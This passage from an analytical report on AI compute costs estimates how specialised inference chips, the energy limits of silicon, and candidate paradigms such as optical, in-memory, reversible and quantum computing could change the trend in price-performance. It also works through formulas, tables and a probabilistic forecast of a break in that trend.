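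Independent comparisons mostly leave these chips out. Epoch AI's price series covers neither Groq nor Cerebras. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* listed only GPUs from AMD and Nvidia. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* lists Nvidia and AMD GPUs and Google TPUs among the entries in an industry benchmark, but the benchmark measures training, which most specialised inference chips aren't designed for. Without a measured cost per token at a stated speed, forecasters can't reliably say how much cheaper the new designs are.

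The comparison is also difficult because GPUs keep improving after their owners buy them. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the companies WEKA and Nebius where eight GPUs produced 3.7 times as many tokens per hour once they could store and reuse earlier context on shared drives. WEKA sells storage, so this may be a favourable case. A new chip that produced three times as many tokens per hour as a GPU in the old setup would have had no advantage over a GPU in the improved one.

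### Specialised chips as parts of a GPU system

So far, the new designs supplement conventional accelerators more than they replace them. Nvidia paid about $20 billion to license Groq's technology. In December 2026 it announced a partnership with Cerebras in which GB300s handle prefill and Cerebras machines handle decode. Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) notes that the companies gave no benchmarks or power figures and named no customers. Amazon likewise uses one of its two chips for prefill and the other for decode.

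This division limits the saving. If decode makes up a share *d* of the cost of a job and a new chip does it *k* times more cheaply, then

new cost = old cost × (1 − *d* + *d* ÷ *k*)

Suppose decode is 60% of a job's cost and becomes ten times cheaper. The whole job then costs 46% as much as before, making it about 2.2 times cheaper. Even if decode became free, the job would be only 2.5 times cheaper, because prefill would still cost the same.

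### How adoption changes the average

For the market as a whole, the effect of a new chip depends on how much buyers spend on it. If a share *s* of spending goes to a chip that is *k* times better per dollar than the rest, each dollar buys on average

1 + *s*(*k* − 1)

times as much as it would without the new chip. With *k* = 10 and *s* = 10%, the average rises 1.9-fold. The 49% trend delivers that much in about 1.6 years. The table gives the multiplier for other combinations, with the equivalent years of trend in brackets.

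| Advantage per dollar (*k*) | 3% of spending | 10% of spending | 30% of spending | All spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.03 (0.1) | 1.1 (0.2) | 1.3 (0.7) | 2 (1.7) |
| 5 | 1.12 (0.3) | 1.4 (0.8) | 2.2 (2.0) | 5 (4.0) |
| 10 | 1.27 (0.6) | 1.9 (1.6) | 3.7 (3.3) | 10 (5.8) |
| 50 | 2.5 (2.3) | 5.9 (4.5) | 15.7 (6.9) | 50 (9.8) |

Winning even 10% of spending is hard. Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, so a new design would have needed $6 billion in sales that quarter. Most of the effects in the table are also small compared with the ordinary uncertainty of a forecast, which is at least a factor of three either way after five years. A chip needs both a large advantage and a large share of spending to move the estimate outside that range.

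In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e, for example, had 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar on Epoch AI's measure. Most buyers had already moved on from the H100, so the TPU's advantage over everything else on sale was about 2.6-fold. It accounted for about 6% of tracked spending in the third quarter and 3% in the fourth. By the formula, it raised the market average by 11% in the third quarter, equal to about three months of the trend, and by only 4% in the fourth, equal to about six weeks.

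The 5.9 figure is based on Google's procurement cost. At a markup like Nvidia's, the v6e would have only 1.5 times the H100's performance per dollar and would be a worse buy than the GB300.

TPUs' low share of spending also understates how much computing they do, because a dollar buys more chips at cost than at a marked-up price. Epoch AI finds that Google held more AI compute than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs.

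Custom chips gained ground in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that shipments of TPUs from Broadcom, one of Google's manufacturing partners, doubled in one quarter to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Broadcom expected $21.7 billion of AI chip revenue in the following quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. That figure includes networking chips and accelerators for customers other than Google. Nvidia's total revenue in roughly the same period was $115.8 billion. If custom chips took 15% of spending and kept a 2.6-fold advantage in compute per dollar, they would raise the average by 24%, or about half a year of trend. The advantage would shrink as more of them were sold to outside customers at market prices.

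### Adoption can look like a faster trend

While buyers are switching to a better chip, the average amount of computing per dollar grows faster than it does for either chip. Suppose a new design offers ten times as much computing per dollar as the old one and goes from no sales to 30% of spending in three years, while all chips improve by 49% a year. The average then grows about 130% a year during the switch and returns to 49% once the new chip's share stops rising. A forecaster who extended the trend from those three years for another five would expect a dollar to buy 65 times as much computing, instead of the correct figure of about seven times.

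A forecaster can avoid this mistake by tracking *k* and *s* separately. They would use the old design's own growth rate for the trend and add only the further share that the new design seems likely to win. This requires sales figures for the new chip, which are hard to get because Groq and Cerebras are absent from the main price series.

A single buyer can ignore the market share and start from a quote for its own workload, because the saving depends on the workload. A company that serves an AI model to users who pay for fast replies might move all its decode work to a specialised chip and get the full saving on that work, while a company that trains models might get none.

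## When a new computing paradigm would break the trend

GPUs, TPUs and specialised inference chips all calculate with silicon transistors, so even a large shift between them would not change the underlying technology. The transistor trend could end if transistors reached a physical limit, which would slow the fall in prices, or if a cheaper technology replaced them, which would speed it up.

Cotra expects compute prices to halve every 2.5 years in the long run, while the superforecasters expect halving to take 4.1 years. Hadshar attributes this gap mainly to different views on whether new technologies such as optical computing will cut prices substantially.

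### The energy limit of silicon

Nearly all processors use CMOS, a way of building digital logic from pairs of transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many operations such a processor could ever perform per joule. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

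Physics sets a minimum for the first term. Erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times that much energy to switch reliably. Today, the wires probably use more energy than the transistors, and their capacitance per metre barely changed between 2007 and 2022.

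Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a wide range. For example, they assumed 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation and a voltage of 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. Random draws from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule.

If energy rises with the square of the number of bits, the estimated limit on energy efficiency is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the remaining gain is between 40-fold and 1,000-fold. If energy efficiency keeps improving by a factor of 1.34 a year, as it has in leading AI supercomputers, a 207-fold gain would take 18 years from the H100's release, until about 2040.

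The estimate could overstate the possible improvement because it counts only the wires near the arithmetic circuits. In Ho and colleagues' figures, reading one bit from ordinary memory takes about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), over 30 times the energy of a 16-bit operation. A job that constantly reads memory would therefore stop improving sooner unless memory improved too.

The limit also applies only to chips of the same general type as today's. Ho and colleagues assumed that processors are digital, represent data as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic, and lose the energy of each switch as heat. Optical, in-memory and reversible computing each violate at least one of these assumptions.

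### Why energy comes to dominate the cost

Electricity is a small cost today. Ho and colleagues calculate that powering a $30,000 H100 for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $3,000. At that ratio, about $91 million of a $100 million job goes to hardware and about $9 million to electricity, so the job would still cost about $9 million if chips became free.

Chip prices can keep falling as long as manufacturing gets cheaper and margins shrink, but electricity costs fall only if chips become more efficient or power gets cheaper. If price-performance grows 49% a year and energy efficiency grows 34%, electricity would cost as much as hardware after about 22 years. If efficiency stopped improving, the two costs would be equal after six years.

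Lower profit margins would bring that point closer. A B200 costs Nvidia about $6,400 to make, and at its rated power of about 1,000 watts it uses roughly $4,400 of electricity in five years. If Nvidia sold it at cost, electricity would already be about 40% of the combined cost.

### The ceiling in GATE

Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, described in *GATE* (2025), caps hardware efficiency at 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar. Efficiency starts at 10¹⁸, based on an H100 that costs $40,000. Growth of 49% a year would close that 100,000-fold gap in about 29 years.

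Epoch AI derived the ceiling from Ho and colleagues' energy limit of about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. It assumed that electricity falls from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, so a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁸ joules. That is enough for roughly 10²⁴ operations, or about 10²³ a year over ten years.

This calculation starts from a 16-bit speed but uses a ceiling for 4-bit operations. The table shows how much this mismatch and the other assumptions affect the result.

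| Basis of the ceiling | FLOP per year per dollar | Years to reach it at 49% |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of Epoch AI's range | 10²¹ | 17 |
| 16-bit limit, electricity at 1 cent | 10²² | 23 |
| Epoch AI's default | 10²³ | 29 |
| High end of Epoch AI's range | 10²⁵ | 40 |

A 16-bit limit with electricity still at 10 cents would also give about 10²¹, so the low end of the range isn't especially pessimistic.

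In GATE, progress slows long before it reaches the ceiling. The model multiplies the growth rate by the share of the gap that remains, measured in logarithms:

growth = growth without a limit × (log ceiling − log current level) ÷ (log ceiling − log starting level)

If growth without a limit stays at 49% a year, a job that costs $100 million today follows these paths:

| Years ahead | Plain trend | With the default ceiling |
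|---|---|---|
| 5 | $14 million | $16 million |
| 10 | $1.9 million | $3.4 million |
| 20 | $34,000 | $320,000 |

Even the lowest ceiling raises the five-year cost to only $18 million. A forecaster can therefore ignore the physical limit for a purchase in 2030 but not for one in 2045. However, the gradual slowdown is an assumption of the model, and real progress could continue without slowing until it met a specific obstacle.

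### Computing with light

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix-vector multiplication, in which the chip multiplies a grid of weights by a list of inputs and adds up the products. *Programmable photonics enabled by ferroionic two-dimensional materials* (2026) puts this operation's share of computing resources at about 90%. An optical processor encodes the inputs as the brightness of light beams and sends them through tunable elements that each transmit a set fraction of the light. Detectors then add up the light, so the multiplication happens in one pass. If optical processors made the multiplications free and the other 10% stayed the same, the computation would cost a tenth as much.

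The main argument for computing with light is that it uses less energy. A digital chip uses energy for each of the *N*² multiplications needed to multiply a vector by an *N* × *N* matrix. According to *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026), an optical processor uses energy only at its inputs and outputs, so its energy use grows only with *N*.

This argument leaves out some large costs. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra et al., 2025) models three optical designs together with the electronics that convert digital numbers to light and back. Light leaks away or splits as it crosses the chip, so larger matrices need stronger lasers. Laser power grows as *N*^1.5 in a design that uses tiny rings to set the weights, and as *N*^2.5 in a crossbar, which splits every beam across all the outputs. In a mesh of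 interferometers, which steer light by making beams interfere, the loss grows exponentially.

The table compares the results with transistor chips. The GPU figures are peak speeds divided by rated power.

| Processor | Trillion operations per joule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 | specification |
| H100, 8-bit | 2.8 | specification |
| B200, 4-bit | 10 | specification |
| Lightmatter, optical, 16-bit | 0.8 | built chip |
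| Lightelligence, optical | 2.4 | built chip |
| IBM Hermes, analog in-memory | 9.8 | built chip |
| Optical ring design | up to 15 | model |
| Optical interferometer mesh | up to 10 | model |
| Optical crossbar | up to 0.4 | model |
| CMOS limit, 16-bit | 290 | model |

Lightmatter's photonic chip is probably the best demonstration on real AI models so far. The company's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) reports 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second from 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power. The chip ran image, language and game-playing networks with nearly the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic. But an H100 is 15 times as fast and performs about 1.7 times as many operations per joule. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) describes a Lightelligence chip with a latency of 3 nanoseconds, but its builders demonstrated it on an optimisation problem, not a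 language model.

Published efficiency comparisons for photonic computing need checking. A table in *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* lists Lightmatter's 65.5 trillion operations per second as operations per second per watt, which overstates the efficiency about 80-fold. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) estimates 36.5 picojoules per multiply-add and calls this 220 to 330 times better than Nvidia's GPUs, but an H100 at peak speed uses only about 1.4 picojoules. The claim could be true only of a GPU running at less than 0.02% of its peak speed. That may happen with a very small network, but it doesn't indicate how much energy a large one would use.

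Optical computing is also hard to scale up. Lightmatter's chip multiplies matrices of 128 × 128 numbers, so a large model's 8,192 × 8,192 matrix would have to be split into 4,096 pieces, each with its own weights to load. An H100 also does about 25 times as much 16-bit calculation per square millimetre as Lightmatter's chip. Making optical chips in older, cheaper factories might make up for some of that difference, but fabrication errors get harder to correct as the optical circuits grow. Lightmatter says it is now fully committed to connecting chips with light.

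Optical connections could lower the cost of AI clusters, but they move data and don't perform the matrix arithmetic. *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch* (Downing, October 2026) describes an eight-port laboratory switch for linking GPUs. Google's mirror-based switches already have 136 ports. Better switches would probably continue the existing price trend rather than break it.

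Other companies are still trying to sell optical processors. Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*, a press release from November 2026, claims that Lumai's servers could cut power use by 90% and reduce the total cost of ownership to about a tenth of a GPU system's. The servers would handle prefill, where many tokens share the same weights, and silicon chips would handle decode.

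Lower power use alone can't produce the claimed cost saving. Using 90% less electricity would cut the cost of the $100 million job by only about $8 million. Savings on cooling and buildings would add to that, but most of a tenfold reduction would have to come from cheaper hardware, and the release gives no price.

*Фотонный процессор Q.ANT начал пилотную работу в облаке провайдера* (2026) describes a trial of the German company Q.ANT's photonic processors at the cloud company IONOS. The processors are designed to compute complex nonlinear functions, while GPUs still do the bulk multiplications and additions, so they don't speed up the matrix arithmetic that current models use. Developers would have to adapt their models to benefit. In simulations, Q.ANT found a four- to fivefold energy saving, but its chief executive says the company hasn't yet shown it on real hardware.

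Q.ANT's newer photonic processor, the NPU Gen 2+, adds optical circuits for Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies. Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+* reports that the processor helped run a language model in November 2026. It worked alongside an AMD GPU, according to ServerNews' *Фотонные сопроцессоры Q.ANT NPU Gen 2+ ускорят работу ИИ*, and Q.ANT plans commercial systems for the second half of 2027.

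### Calculating inside the memory

Analog in-memory computing stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. The inputs are voltages, and the current through each cell is the voltage times the conductance. The currents add up along each wire, so the grid of cells performs a matrix-vector multiplication without moving the weights, which could make decode cheaper.

IBM's Hermes chip, which IBM researchers described in 2023, has the best measured energy efficiency in Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues' 2025 comparison. It performs 9.8 trillion operations per joule with 8-bit inputs and weights equivalent to about 4 bits. That is 3.4 times the H100's 8-bit figure but no better than the B200's 4-bit figure.

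Capacity is a large obstacle. The Hermes chip has 64 cores with 256 × 256 weights each, or about 4.2 million weights. A model with 100 billion weights would need roughly 24,000 such chips. The stored values also drift, and every multiplication still needs converters between digital and analog signals. The technology suits fixed weights better than the intermediate results a language model keeps for each user, because those results change with every token. Volume production would therefore require much denser memory cells and models that tolerate small errors.

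### Reversible logic

An ordinary CMOS circuit loses the energy stored in a transistor or wire each time it switches. A reversible circuit moves the charge gradually and recovers most of that energy. It also keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs, so it avoids the minimum heat that erasing bits would produce. In principle, it could perform any digital calculation, including matrix multiplication.

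Reversible logic saves energy by switching slowly. Doubling the time for each step roughly halves the energy lost. Consider a $100 million computing job that spends $9 million on electricity and the rest on hardware. Running it at half speed would cut the electricity bill to $4.5 million, but finishing in the same time would require twice as many chips, raising the total to about $186 million. Reversible logic therefore makes economic sense only once electricity costs much more than hardware.

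There seems to be no measured result from 2025 or 2026 for a reversible processor running a complete AI model. Ho and colleagues note that designers would have to substantially rework circuits so that signals arrive at the right times. A manufacturer would also need design software and a way to supply and recover energy across a large chip.

### Quantum computing

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Its operations make the possible answers interfere with one another, so a measurement is likely to return a correct one. This works for problems with a suitable structure, such as factoring large numbers or simulating molecules.

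Quantum computers don't speed up the matrix arithmetic that AI uses. Multiplying a vector by an *N* × *N* matrix of stored weights takes about *N*² ordinary multiplications, and loading those *N*² weights into a quantum computer takes about as many steps. Reading out all the results then requires running the computation repeatedly. Some quantum algorithms for linear algebra avoid part of this work, but only for specially structured data or when the user needs just a summary of the answer.

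Quantum computing is probably the weakest of the four candidates for AI, though Cotra and some tournament teams named it as a possible source of cheaper compute. In the best-known recent result, Google reported in October 2025 that its Willow chip had run a physics calculation about 13,000 times as fast as a leading supercomputer could, but this is not evidence about the price of a FLOP. Lightmatter, which has a competing product, lists error correction, scale and keeping qubits stable as the remaining problems.

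### Signs that the old trend has ended

A laboratory record isn't enough to abandon the trend, partly because silicon keeps improving. If a new device is five times cheaper than a GPU today but takes four years to reach customers, GPUs on the 49% trend will have caught up by then. Five kinds of evidence would be more convincing together:

- Independent measurements on full workloads. The tests should include memory, conversion between light and electricity, and any helper chips.
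- A quoted price. Energy per operation doesn't reveal what a buyer pays for the machine.
- Volume manufacturing. The seller needs a factory, suppliers and enough working chips per wafer. Q.ANT says it could take an order for 100,000 processors but isn't sure that its suppliers could keep up.
- Working software. Customers should be able to run current models without months of rewriting. Q.ANT supports C++ and Python, but models built for GPUs still need changes.
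- Repeat orders. A first order may be an experiment, while a second suggests that the machine saved its owner money.

Independent tests are becoming easier to get. The MLPerf benchmark is peer-reviewed and open to any architecture, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). In Britain, ARIA (2026), a government research funder, describes a £50 million laboratory that puts new hardware into complete racks and compares it with commercial systems on real workloads. It will receive Lumai's servers. ARIA also funds the benchmark in EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), which measures cost as well as performance across different kinds of hardware. ARIA has a stake in its programme's success, but much less reason than a seller to hide a bad result.

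The unit of measurement also matters. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* replays real coding sessions and counts how many AI agents a system can serve per megawatt. This measure is useful where electricity is scarce, but a processor that used little power would score well even if it cost ten times as much as a GPU.

d-Matrix (2026) announced that its inference accelerator was in full production on an established process at the chip maker TSMC, with several years of supply secured. The accelerator uses ordinary transistors, so it isn't a new paradigm, but it is an example of volume manufacturing. None of the four candidates seems to have reached that stage for large AI models.

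An independent measurement and a firm price are enough to start a second price series for the new technology. It makes sense to keep using the old series until the other three signs appear, and then to use the series for whichever technology buyers choose.

### Including a break without predicting its date

A forecaster can assign a yearly probability to a break and weight two price paths by it. With a constant yearly chance *h*, the probability of a break within *t* years is

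*p* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*

If the chance of a paradigm change is 3% a year, the chance of at least one is 14% within 5 years, 26% within 10 and 46% within 20. The 3% is an assumption, but it has some historical support, since the four changes since about 1900, from mechanical devices to integrated circuits, average 3.2% a year. All four happened by the 1960s, however, so the rate may now be lower. Kurzweil's century-long curve in effect assumes that such changes will keep coming on schedule. At 1% a year, the 20-year probability is 18%, and at 5% it is 64%.

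The next step is to combine the costs:

expected cost = (1 − *p*) × cost on the old trend + *p* × cost after a break

Suppose each year has a 3% chance of a break that makes compute ten times cheaper than the trend. After five years, the $100 million job costs $13.6 million without a break and $1.4 million with one, so the expected cost is about $11.9 million. The median is still $13.6 million, because a break by then is less likely than not. The probability that a break has happened doesn't pass 50% until the 23rd year.

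Each path also has ordinary forecast error, so the table adds the earlier correlated-shock error bands to both. The low and high figures are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Years ahead | Forecast | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Trend only | $4.3 million | $14 million | $44 million |
| 5 | With possible break | $1.0 million | $12 million | $41 million |
| 10 | Trend only | $270,000 | $1.9 million | $13 million |
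| 10 | With possible break | $64,000 | $1.2 million | $11 million |
| 20 | Trend only | $1,100 | $34,000 | $1.1 million |
| 20 | With possible break | $240 | $12,000 | $590,000 |

The five-year median falls by only about 14%, because costs will most likely still follow the old trend. The low end of the range falls by three quarters, because very low costs were unlikely under the old trend and even a 14% chance of a tenfold drop now accounts for most of their probability. After 20 years, the two paths are almost equally likely, so the median falls further.

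Someone budgeting for 2031 can therefore use the ordinary trend with little loss of accuracy. But the earliest date at which a very large training run could become affordable depends on unlikely outcomes, and estimates of those are very sensitive to the assumed 3% chance and tenfold gain.

The constant yearly chance is probably too high for the next few years, because a technology that will take over the market by 2028 should already have a price and a factory. A forecaster could use 1% a year until one of the candidates passes an independent test, then raise it.

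The twenty-year figures also leave out the physical limit. With GATE's default ceiling, the job would cost about $320,000 after 20 years instead of $34,000. A new paradigm that cut prices tenfold would then lower the cost to about $32,000, close to the $34,000 from the trend alone. The old growth rate could therefore still be right for 2046 even if silicon slows down, but only if another technology replaces it in time.
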